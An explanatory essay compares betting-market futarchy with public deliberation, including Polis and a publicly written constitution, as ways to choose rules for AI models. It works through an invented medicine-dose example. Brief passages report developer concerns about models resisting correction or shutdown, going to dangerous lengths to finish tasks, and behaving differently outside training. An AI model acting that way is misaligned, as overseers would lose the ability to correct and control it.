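# Betting markets or public deliberation: two ways to decide the rules for AI

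## Who sets the rules for AI, and what a choice of rule requires

An AI rule is a requirement for how an AI system behaves or how a developer releases it. Companies write these rules for their own models, and legislatures write them into law. Two kinds of proposals would change who chooses the rules. In futarchy, a form of government devised by the economist Robin Hanson, voters decide what they want, and the government adopts the policy that traders in betting markets expect to deliver it. Under public deliberation, members of the public would judge the rules themselves. They might answer surveys, sit in citizens' assemblies, or contribute to a collective constitution, a list of principles for an AI model that organisers draw from the public's statements and votes.

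### Who decides at present

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that humans can understand. It must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, a provision aimed at models that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company worked on the document for five to six months, consulted experts, and then asked for public comments over six weeks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said some questions were still open, such as how a model should interact with someone in a sensitive state. Microsoft decides what to do with the comments, and it then plans to train its models on the code. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for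 AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, has a similar history. Anyone on the staff can propose a change, and a group from research, product, safety, legal and other departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and what the company calls efforts to gather democratic inputs. OpenAI credits them with many changes since the first version in 2024. Users and developers can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules.

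Companies that write their own rules can reach different answers. In the constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. Microsoft says in its draft that its AI is not conscious, and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare.

The European Union's AI Act is the legal example. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopted it in 2024 on a proposal from the European Commission. Part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Providers of the most advanced ones must notify the Commission that they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that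 month that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. National authorities deal with other AI systems inside their own borders, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Commission acts through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. Officials can first demand documents. If these are not enough, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to source code if needed. They can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed 9 billion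 euros.

The elected legislature left some questions open. The duty to reduce systemic risk, for example, does not specify what a company must do. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the AI Office developed with providers and other interested parties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. When a company under scrutiny offers its own commitments, the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission calls private technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers in reserve. European voters therefore influence the Act indirectly, through the people they elect, while officials and companies work out much of what it means in practice.

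### The two judgements inside a choice of rule

Adopting Microsoft's rule on shutdown took a judgement about which outcomes are good, because somebody at the company had to want humans to stay in control. It also took a forecast that writing the requirement down, and training models on it, would help keep them in control.

OpenAI argues that better AI will not remove the need for value judgements. In mathematics, which has an objective test of success, an intelligent model can often do without detailed rules. But on ethical questions, the company says, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". OpenAI also acknowledges several problems that make a rule's effects hard to forecast. Its released models do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and a model can give the right outputs in training for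 the wrong reasons, then act differently in a new situation. A forecaster has to predict how the model will turn out, and then how millions of people will respond to it.

An invented case shows how the two judgements interact. A developer is about to release a general-purpose assistant. People will ask it about medicine doses, such as how much of a painkiller an adult can take in a day or whether two drugs are safe to combine. Under the *answering rule*, the assistant gives a detailed answer with warnings. Under the *referral rule*, it tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist. Two options are enough for this example, though real rules could fall anywhere between them. In OpenAI's scheme, a dose rule could also be a default that a hospital's software switches off.

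Some of the questions that this choice raises are about values:

- How much does it matter that someone who cannot easily see a clinician gets an answer (access)?
- Should an adult be free to have the information and take the risk (autonomy)?
- How much inconvenience to many people is it worth accepting to prevent one overdose (safety)?

Others are about facts, and in the invented case nobody knows the answers when the developer has to choose:

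- Would detailed answers lead to more overdoses, or to fewer?
- Would referrals delay care, for how many people, and with what harm?
- How many of the users whom the assistant turned away would go to a worse source?

Suppose, to use invented figures, that for every million users the answering rule leads to three more overdoses a year than the referral rule but spares 200 people a delay in getting care. Two people can agree on these facts and still choose different rules. Someone who counts an overdose as 50 times as bad as a delay will choose to answer, because 3 × 50 is 150, which is less than 200. Someone who counts it as 100 times as bad will choose to refer, because 3 × 100 is 300. If the second person then learns that the true number of extra overdoses is one, the comparison becomes 100 against 200, and that person switches to the answering rule without changing their values.

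### How a price becomes a forecast

Futarchy would give the factual half of the problem to traders. It relies on prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. For example, a contract might pay one dollar if overdoses rise next year and nothing if they do not. If it trades at 30 cents, a trader who thinks the chance of a rise is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 20% sells, which pushes the price down. Trading slows when nobody with money to spare sees a profit worth taking. The price then serves as a forecast, with 30 cents meaning roughly a 30% chance.

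Prices only roughly match what traders believe, because traders have limited funds and dislike losses, and may stop trading before the price reaches what they believe. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson concedes that the prices are imperfect. One known flaw is a long-shot bias, a tendency to misprice unlikely outcomes, which seems to appear when trading is expensive. Hanson argues for markets because of their incentives. Anyone who sees that a price is wrong can make money by trading on the error, and people who do not know that they are poorly informed eventually lose their stake and stop trading.

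To choose between the rules, the developer needs a forecast of overdoses under each one, not just an overall forecast. Hanson's method for this uses conditional contracts, which are bets that are cancelled and refunded unless a stated condition is met. Traders in one market bet on the outcome if the developer adopts the answering rule, and traders in another bet on the outcome if it adopts the referral rule. A set of such markets, one for each option, is called a decision market.

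The refund is what makes the price conditional. Say that a trader pays *x* for a contract in the answering market, expects it to pay *h* if the developer adopts the answering rule, and puts the chance of adoption at *p*. With probability *p* the bet stands and the trader gains *h* − *x* on average. Otherwise the trader gets the money back and gains nothing. The expected profit is therefore

*p* × (*h* − *x*).

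The expected profit is positive whenever *x* is less than *h*, however likely adoption is. A trader can therefore judge whether the contract is underpriced without guessing which rule the developer will adopt, although a small *p* makes the profit small. Trading then moves the price towards *h*, the expected outcome if the developer adopts the rule.

To bet on an outcome, traders need a number. In futarchy this is the welfare measure, which voters' representatives define in advance and officials measure afterwards. In the invented case it might be a harm score that counts one point for each delay in care and 100 for each overdose, per million users, over the year after release. Counting an overdose as 100 times as bad as a delay is a value judgment. If a contract pays one cent a point, and the price is 6.40 dollars in the answering market and 5.80 in the referral market, traders expect 640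 points of harm under the answering rule and 580 under the referral rule. The developer therefore adopts the referral rule. Because the answering rule isn't adopted, traders in that market get refunds and no one finds out whether 640 was right. The gap of 60 points may also not be an effect of the rule, because a price conditional on a decision can reflect other things that tend to go with that decision.

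### How members of the public can judge a rule

A survey is the simplest way to ask people about rules for AI. The campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* publishes a poll in which 83% agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly. On a broader question, 77% said that AI must stay under human control, while 11% preferred to give it more independence for speed and scale. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, since whoever writes the questions decides which options people see. Respondents also answer on the spot, using what they already know.

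On Polis, an online tool, participants rather than researchers write most of the statements to be voted on. They submit short statements, such as "An assistant should give the maximum dose if the user says it is an emergency", and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They do not reply to each other. The software groups people by their pattern of votes, so organisers can see which statements split the groups and which have support in all of them. In the medicine case, one group might favour answers and another referrals, while both support the emergency statement, which neither of the developer's two options had allowed for.

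A citizens' assembly involves far fewer people than a survey, but each puts in much more time and effort. Organisers select residents by lot, a method called sortition, and usually adjust the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education. The members hear evidence, question experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. An assembly on medicine doses could spend a day with pharmacists, emergency doctors and patients who live far from a clinic before making its recommendations, whereas a survey respondent would have perhaps half a minute to answer. The drawback is that members who have learned so much about an issue no longer think about it quite as the wider public does.

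### Who judges the consequences

All of these methods, like futarchy, get their values from the public. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposes that voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee how it is measured, and speculators bet on which policies would achieve it. He intends the scheme to be neutral between ideologies, so it could produce extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters asked for and what speculators thought would work. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that democracy aggregates both values and information but handles information badly, which is the only part he would replace.

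Someone who answers a survey about medicine doses is both predicting what each rule would do and judging what matters. Suppose 70% choose the referral rule. Some of them may have chosen it because they expect fewer overdoses. If referrals drove people to worse sources and overdoses rose, these respondents would have voted against their own wishes, and a good forecast would have served them better. Others may think that a machine should not give medical advice at all, whatever the outcomes. A forecast of overdoses would not help them, and a harm score that counts only overdoses and delays leaves out what they care about. The 70% figure does not show how many people hold each view.

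Deliberation can also partly separate the two judgements. In the Declaration's poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Those respondents set a condition and left part of the factual judgement to scientists. An assembly that hears from pharmacists does something similar, except that its members decide for themselves whom to believe. Hanson would leave that decision to people with money at stake. Anyone who prefers his arrangement has to believe both that traders would predict the effects of a rule better than briefed residents or a panel of experts would, and that what the public wants from AI can be written down as a number before anyone knows the result.

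## The case for letting betting markets choose the rule

Hanson first posted his idea for decision markets online on 25 April 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), an anniversary post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he calls it a simple combination of two older ideas. Economists had long known that speculative markets, where people trade in the hope of profiting from later prices, are good at pooling information, and that information is most valuable when it bears on a specific decision.

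By 2000 Hanson had extended the idea to a whole government, a proposal he calls futarchy. He writes that futarchy looks attractive to anyone who accepts three assumptions: democracies fail largely because they do not pool enough of the available information, speculative markets are the best general institutions we know of for pooling it, and people can tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones after the fact.

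### Why democracies would need the help

Hanson's argument starts with bad policies, which he defines as policies that hurt most voters. If voters would have rejected such a policy had they all known its effects, and somebody did know or could have found out, then the democracy failed to get people to acquire and share the information. Hanson thinks this happens often. His main evidence is the huge variation in economic growth between countries over two centuries, including between democracies. He attributes an important part of this variation to policies that relevant experts knew were bad.

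He also cites surveys in which only 29% of American adults could name their congressman. But his argument does not rely much on ignorance, because in theory a democracy can survive it. Voters' random errors would average out in a large election, and uninformed people could follow informed ones. He worries more that people often know what the experts think and disagree anyway. On tariffs and immigration, policy tends to be closer to public opinion than to expert advice. Many case studies also suggest that governments use academics to justify decisions they have already made.

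Hanson argues in his manifesto that putting experts in charge would not solve the problem, because they might act in their own interest and would soon stop being the people who know most. A betting market needs no official list of experts. A pharmacist who has noticed what people do after a chatbot refuses to help them can trade on that knowledge without anyone's permission.

The growth evidence is loose, though. Countries also keep bad policies because the people who gain from them hold power, and those people would learn nothing new from a market price. Hanson accepts that failures of commitment and coordination play a part, but finds it hard to imagine nations adopting so many bad policies if everyone knew they were bad. Applying his argument to AI rules raises a further doubt, because it assumes that somebody knows the answer or could find it. Economists have long experience with tariffs,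 but assistants that answer medical questions for millions of people are new. A market can combine what pharmacists, poison centres and developers each know about these assistants, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has.

Hanson defends the third assumption, about measuring welfare, by noting that economists already recommend policies because statistics link them to higher GDP. Anyone who accepts such a study, he says, should also accept a market estimate of the same effect, because traders can read the study too, and if they still disagree with it they probably have good reasons.

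### From a measure of welfare to a law

Hanson calls the representatives' welfare measure GDP+. In his simplest version, it is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the year before. The square root makes extra income count for less as a country gets richer. Another version takes the square root of each group's income and adds up the results. If two groups earn 100 and 400, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. If each earned 250, total income would be the same but the sum would be about 31.6, so the measure favours a more equal split. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, happiness and the environment, give some weight to foreigners or animals, and subtract heavily for violations of basic rights.

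A rule about medicine doses would never visibly move GDP+. Hanson concedes that this is true of most single decisions, and he proposes nesting one market inside another. Traders might first approve a general policy on how to decide about stadiums. Under that policy, traders in other markets would judge each stadium by a narrower measure, such as regional welfare or the stadium's profits. Similarly, a country could use a market on GDP+ to approve a scheme in which markets on a health index choose the rules for medical answers by AI.

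Suppose a country has done this. Its health index runs from 0 to 100, higher is better, and it combines overdoses, delays in care and ease of access. Bets will settle on its value in ten years. Somebody now proposes the referral rule as a law for all assistants. Without it, developers remain free to let their models answer. Hanson's design would then work roughly as follows:

1. The proposer pays a fee. Hanson's illustrative figure is $100,000, which the proposer gets back ten times over if the proposal passes.
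2. Two markets open, one on the index if the proposal becomes law and one on the index if it does not.
3. People trade during a short, fixed window. The price settles at 62 in the "with" market and 58 in the "without" market.
4. Officials check whether the gap is clear. One test Hanson offers is that it must be at least twice the bid-ask spread (the distance between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell) in both markets, on average, in each of two consecutive weeks. A gap of four points passes if neither spread is wider than two.
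5. Officials check a further market, which bets on welfare as representatives will define it a year from now. If it clearly forecasts that the law would lower welfare on that later definition, the proposal fails. This gives representatives time to repair a mistake in the measure.
6. Otherwise the proposal becomes law immediately. The exchange cancels all "without" trades and settles the "with" trades in ten years.

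Nobody votes on the referral rule. The representatives influence it only through the index, which they might later change. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Futarchy Details*, Hanson revises parts of the design. He would auction a limited number of proposal slots, so that traders can keep up with the proposals, and use a statistical model to judge whether a price gap is more than noise.

### What a trader gains or loses

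A contract pays the final value of the index. Someone who expects the index to reach 66 under the referral rule will buy a "with" contract at 62. The seller in effect buys the opposite contract, which pays 100 minus the index, for the remaining 38 points. The two stakes always add up to 100, as do the two payouts, so the exchange can issue the pair without risking its own money.

| Trade | Rule adopted, index ends at 70 | Rule adopted, index ends at 55 | Rule rejected, index ends at 70 | Rule rejected, index ends at 55 |
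|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "with" at 62 | Gains 8 | Loses 7 | Refund | Refund |
| Sells "with" at 62 | Loses 8 | Gains 7 | Refund | Refund |
| Buys "without" at 58 | Refund | Refund | Gains 12 | Loses 3 |
| Sells "without" at 58 | Refund | Refund | Loses 12 | Gains 3 |

Hanson also describes a way to get the same price without cancelling anything. The exchange issues one asset that pays the index, as a fraction *W* of one unit, if the rule passes, and another that pays one whole unit if the rule passes. Both are worthless if it fails. Traders swap some amount of the second for the first, and the rate of exchange is

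E[*W* if the rule passes, otherwise 0] ÷ P(rule passes) = E[*W* | rule passes].

If the rule has a 50% chance of passing and traders expect an index of 0.62 when it does, the first asset is worth 0.31 and the second 0.50. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.62. If the chance is only 10%, the assets are worth 0.062 and 0.10, and the result is still 0.62.

### Why the bets should not pay in cash

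Each bet would tie up a trader's money for ten years. Suppose a broad stock fund will double in value over that time. A trader who pays 62 dollars for a contract worth an expected 66 makes about 6%, while the same 62 dollars in the fund would have become 124. So nobody would pay more than about half the expected index. The two prices would fall to roughly 31 and 29, the gap between them would shrink from four points to two, and both would shift whenever investors changed their expectations of future returns.

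Hanson's solution is to have bets pay in a base asset that people would be content to hold for years anyway, such as index-fund shares or inflation-protected government bonds. In his example, each welfare contract would pay 0.127 index-fund shares if GDP+ were 0.127. The trader in the health market would pay 0.62 of a share and expect 0.66 back, a 6% gain on top of the fund's growth. Refunds are also made in shares, so a trader whose bet is cancelled still gets the fund's growth. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) recommends the same approach for bets on central bank policy, because a long bet has to compete with other investments.

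Some distortion remains even with the base asset. Investors tend to value a payout less if it arrives when asset prices in general are high, so market prices differ from plain forecasts. Hanson says the definitions of welfare and of the base asset should ideally correct for this.

### Markets that only advise or veto

Hanson imagined firms trying the system first, then government agencies, then nations. A company might open one market in its shares conditional on dismissing the chief executive this quarter, and another conditional on keeping him. If the "dismiss" price were clearly higher, the company's charter would require the board to dismiss him. A central bank might run three markets each week, for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them unchanged. An AI company could start on a similar scale, by letting markets choose one default setting in its rulebook.

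Betting markets can compare more than two or three options. The Tony Blair Institute describes a school board with ten million dollars and three ideas for raising literacy scores. The board commits to the programme with the highest price and voids the bets on the others, but it can scrap all three if every price is very low. A regulator could compare several wordings of a dose rule in the same way.

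In an advisory market, officials would see 62 and 58 and then decide for themselves. They might know something the traders do not, or care about something the index leaves out. Hanson's chapter *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* (2006) is about this version. One of its examples is the Policy Analysis Market, which he helped design to forecast trends in the Middle East conditional on American policy choices. Critics labelled it "Terrorism Futures", and its sponsors cancelled it in July 2003, so even a market with no formal power can be politically hard to run. Another reason Hanson prefers binding markets is that when officials know more than traders do, an advisory price can partly reflect guesses about what the officials know.

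Ordinary prediction markets already give hints of this kind. In July 2026 a scandal raised the market's probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary in Maine from 9% to 96%. At the same time, the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides the 9-point gain by the 87-point change and concludes that traders thought Platner was costing the party about 10 points. The calculation works only if the scandal did not affect the party's chances in any other way. A pair of conditional markets would have given the party a cleaner estimate before the scandal, when it would have been more useful.

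A veto would give markets more power than an advisory role. The legislature would still write and pass laws as it does now, but a bill would fail if its "with" price were clearly below its "without" price. The referral rule, at 62 with and 58 without, would survive if legislators passed it. If the prices were reversed, it would fail even after a unanimous vote. A veto is the cautious choice for people who only partly trust the traders, because a mistaken price could block a good law but could not impose a bad one.

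### Futarchy for online organisations

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought futarchy would suit decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is an online group that holds its money and carries out its decisions through software on a blockchain, a ledger shared between many computers. In *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014), Buterin argued that governments were unlikely to adopt the system soon because national politics is full of disagreement about values. A DAO can simply try to raise the price of its own token, the digital coin it issues.

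In his scheme, a DAO creates new tokens each round and must decide who receives them. Anyone can make a proposal. For each proposal, the software hands out two kinds of temporary coin and opens a market where people trade one for the other. If the proposal wins, the first kind converts into a fixed amount of an outside currency and the second into a fixed amount of the DAO's token. If it loses, both become worthless. The exchange rate between the coins is therefore a forecast of the token's value if that proposal wins, calculated by the same division as with Hanson's pair of conditional assets. After about two weeks, the software pays whichever proposal has the highest average price.

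Buterin made these changes partly to get more people to trade. In an ordinary betting market, every gain is someone else's loss, so a person who suspects that others know more has good reason to stay away, and if everyone reasons like that, nobody trades. In the DAO, people receive the coins automatically and are in the market unless they choose to leave. The scheme also limits the damage from a bad decision, because at worst somebody wastes that round's new tokens. Anyone can also propose sending the tokens to an address from which nobody can spend them, so a winning project has to beat doing nothing.

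He also identified a weakness that applies to markets on AI rules. Suppose market prices imply that a chief executive adds 30 cents to a share price of about seven dollars, and an analyst believes the true figure is 8 cents. The analyst can bet against the shares conditional on the executive staying. But because the executive will almost certainly stay, this amounts to a bet against the whole company, whose shares could end up 2.50 dollars higher or lower for unrelated reasons. The reward for correcting the error is much smaller than the risk. A trader who thinks the referral rule would add nothing to the health index, when prices imply four points, faces the same problem if an epidemic could move the index by fifteen.

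Buterin concluded that futarchy would probably work better for large decisions than for fine-grained ones. Hanson's nested markets help somewhat, because an index that counted only harm following AI advice would be much less affected by epidemics. But it would also leave out more of what people care about.

Whoever designs such a market has power over the result. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) suggests that futarchy, as an alternative to voting in DAOs, could improve decisions. But the paper warns that a few people might decide a market's design, and the values built into it, even if the members approve the design in a routine vote.

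### How accurate the forecasts are

Hanson says markets should be judged by whether they do better than other institutions facing the same question, and he lists several early comparisons that they won. Betting markets came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, or 76%. Markets on printer sales at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts six times out of eight. Prices for Florida orange juice futures, which are contracts to buy juice at a later date, improved on the government's weather forecasts.

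The 596 cases in the election record are comparisons between polls and the Iowa Electronic Markets, which have run election markets only since 1988. The markets won 451 of these comparisons, but the Tony Blair Institute presents them as 451 correct election calls. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which introduces a test for AI forecasters, cites a later study in which the Iowa markets also won the large majority of comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. Polls are a weak benchmark that early, because they measure how people would vote at the time of the poll.

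Hanson plausibly attributes the markets' success to the greater weight they give people who stake more, whereas a simple poll counts each answer equally. Researchers who studied election markets found that the average trader was biased, expecting the candidate they favoured to win and believing that candidate had won the debates. But market makers, the traders who post the offers that others accept, invested twice as much as the rest and made one sixth as many errors.

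These results are limited evidence about AI rules. In the 2007 version of his paper, Hanson said that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions. A developer choosing a dose rule would probably turn to a panel of toxicologists, and beating an opinion poll is little evidence that traders would beat the panel. Elections and printer sales also recur, so traders can learn from past cases.

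Much more data is now available, because people trade billions of dollars a month on two public exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. An assessment in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covers their markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. The author, who built Google's current internal prediction market, removed sports, cryptocurrency and other categories he considered useless, and cut about 194,000 markets to 6,797 that might help somebody make a decision. He then measured accuracy by calibration and Brier score. If prices are well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events priced at 70% happen. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and a forecast of 35% for something that does not happen scores 0.35², or about 0.12.

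Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate, which fits Hanson's theory. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant link. Accuracy in the useful markets improved until early 2025 and has not improved since, while the typical useful market has been attracting less money. Too few questions appeared on both real-money exchanges and sites where people stake play money or nothing to establish that the exchanges forecast better. The exchanges therefore offer little evidence on how much staking real money improves forecasts.

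Markets on health questions did badly. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, which attracted about $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December, and they did exceed it. One such miss proves little, but the author reports several big misses and says that no hospital system or public health body used the forecasts. A market on medicine doses might well attract just as few traders. Hanson would pay people to trade, with subsidies worth roughly a third of the value that approved proposals add, but somebody would have to fund them for every rule.

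AI might provide the missing traders more cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated in October 2025 that AI systems might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026. But Asterisk's author thinks people may then prefer to ask a chatbot and ignore the market. Hanson's case would still hold if the market remained useful, for example by showing which of several competing AI forecasts to believe.

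### Proposals that involve AI

Very few people have proposed decision markets for AI policy or model behaviour, and no company or government is known to have used one to choose an AI rule. The closest proposal is *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical design for letting the people affected by a deployed AI agent help govern it. It includes an optional decision market, whose price serves as a public forecast of the outcome. When nobody can credibly verify the outcome, the design instead uses peer prediction, which rewards people by comparing their reports with those of others. This alternative would matter for many AI rules, because it would be hard to settle a bet on, for example, whether an assistant had respected users' autonomy.

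Researchers have used conditional markets to help choose AI research projects, a smaller decision than choosing rules that bind a model. Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, asked people to bet on proposed projects before it chose which ones to mentor. Its announcement, *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, invited traders to read the proposals and gave them about two weeks. JasonB, who posted the outcome, reported that three projects had won and that bets on the others would be void.

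Other proposals use markets to govern AI without betting on rules. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes using markets to measure, price and reduce the risks of AI systems. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* recommends that AI companies and donors fund bets on employment and wages in particular occupations, so that governments can plan retraining. The resulting forecasts would inform policy but would not compare one policy with another.

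The existing markets on AI are even less useful to a policymaker. According to Asterisk, they have attracted about $25 million, mostly in bets on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. The article's author doubts that anyone choosing an AI regulation could learn much from them. In *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists questions he would rather see answered, such as whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race. Some of these questions are conditional, some take years to settle and some are hard to settle, and the exchanges can make easy money from sport instead.

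The proposal for markets on AI impacts sets four requirements for a workable contract, which roughly indicate which AI rules could suit Hanson's system. People must be able to check the result, the statistics must be measured the same way throughout the bet, no trader should be able to manipulate them, and enough people must want to trade. National overdose figures would probably meet the first three. The number of overdoses that an AI caused would fail the first, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without it. Hanson's conditional markets avoid that problem in principle, since traders bet on the overall figure with and without the rule, and the rule's effect is inferred from the gap.

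## The case for surveys and publicly written constitutions

Millions of people will live with whatever rule a developer picks for medicine doses, and almost none of them will have helped pick it. Supporters of public input think this is unfair even if the rule is good. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tests ways for the public to steer technology, argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that the public needs a say in how models behave because AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, says much the same in *Collective Constitutional AI*, admitting to an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values, because its own employees wrote the constitution.

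People disagree about values. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) respond to this problem by drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks developers can align an AI without first finding the true moral theory. They need principles that people widely accept as fair, and a fair procedure can supply these even if people still disagree about the content. For example, someone who loses a vote on dose rules still had the same vote as everyone else.

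The most direct way to run such a procedure is to ask people about the rules themselves. Someone who thinks an assistant should never advise on doses can vote for the referral rule in a survey, whereas in Hanson's system they would have to persuade representatives to build that objection into a health index. Many things people want from an assistant, such as courtesy or a willingness to admit mistakes, would also be awkward to turn into a number that settles a bet ten years later.

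### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it. Huang and colleagues believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, they had received many confused or meaningless statements. The filter also excluded people who knew little about AI, although a chatbot's rules affect them too.

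The organisers then wrote 21 seed statements to show the first participants what a usable rule looked like. They adapted seven from Anthropic's constitution. Some were bland ("The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible"), while others were meant to divide people, such as a pair in which one statement put the common good above individual liberty and the other did the reverse. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference, because participants soon added so many statements of their own.

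Participants voted on Polis, where they had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. This change to the usual format cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes for each of the 1,002 participants, although the paper gives the average as 34. By either figure, most people probably did little more than the minimum.

Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements and left 275. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. It removed hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or unintelligible statements, and rewrote some instead of deleting them. Other removals were closer to policy decisions. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and another wanted to keep people with criminal records from using it. The moderators dropped both statements,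 the first because changing a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anyone. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with some of these choices.

### How Polis measures agreement across groups

A simple majority would let a large group impose its rules on a small one. Polis tries to prevent this by first finding groups of people who vote alike. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. The software records an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Nobody votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times. It then turns the votes into a two-dimensional map that places people with similar votes close together. Finally, it tries dividing the people on the map into two, three, four and five clusters, and keeps the number that separates them best.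 Among the 1,002 Americans, it found two groups.

For each statement *s* and group *g*, Polis estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees:

*P*(*g*, *s*) = (1 + number of agrees in *g*) ÷ (2 + number of votes in *g*)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone votes and keep a few early votes from pushing it to an extreme. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagree vote does. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the *group-aware consensus*, a score between 0 and 1.

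Suppose two opinion groups have voted on rules for the medical assistant. Group A cast 198 votes on each statement and group B cast 48. In group A, 169 people agreed with the emergency statement, and in group B, 42 did. The estimates are 170 ÷ 200 = 0.85 and 43 ÷ 50 = 0.86, and their product is 0.73.

| Invented statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
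| Give exact doses to anyone who asks | 197 of 198 | 19 of 48 | 88% | 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Give the maximum dose in an emergency | 169 of 198 | 42 of 48 | 86% | 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.73 |

The first statement has slightly more support overall but a much lower score, because most of group B did not agree with it. The makers of Polis want this result. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which calls the score by another name, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

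This protection depends on how the software draws the groups. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, the score is about 0.72 with two groups but only 0.44 with five, even though opinion is no more divided. The software forms the groups from voting patterns, so they may not match the people a rule would affect most, such as patients who live far from a clinic.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, found a stranger flaw, which is that the score can rise when the same number of supporters is spread less evenly between groups. For example, 100 voters might form groups of 70 and 30, with 60 of the 100 supporting a statement. If support is 60% in both groups, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If instead all 30 members of the small group support it but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, the score rises to 1 × 3/7, or about 0.43, even though most of the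 large group does not support the statement. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so the even split would score higher there.

Blair and colleagues also object to using a single set of groups, which can miss divisions that cut across those groups. Their method scores each statement by using every other statement in turn to divide the participants. It measures the first statement's support among people who approved the other statement and among people who did not, then averages the results over all these divisions. On data from French presidential elections and from Polis, their scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's. This matters for the American exercise because its average participant can have voted on at most about one in seven of the 275 statements.

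### From votes to principles

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's constitution contained that many, and they wanted to train on something similar to a text that had already worked. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723, which means roughly 85% agreement in each of the two groups. The median statement scored 0.70, so many popular statements fell just short. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the researchers would have included more of the public's statements.

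Three people then independently merged statements that made the same point and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined three statements about racism and sexism into one. Anthropic was unsure about this step because keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. The researchers also reworded every statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

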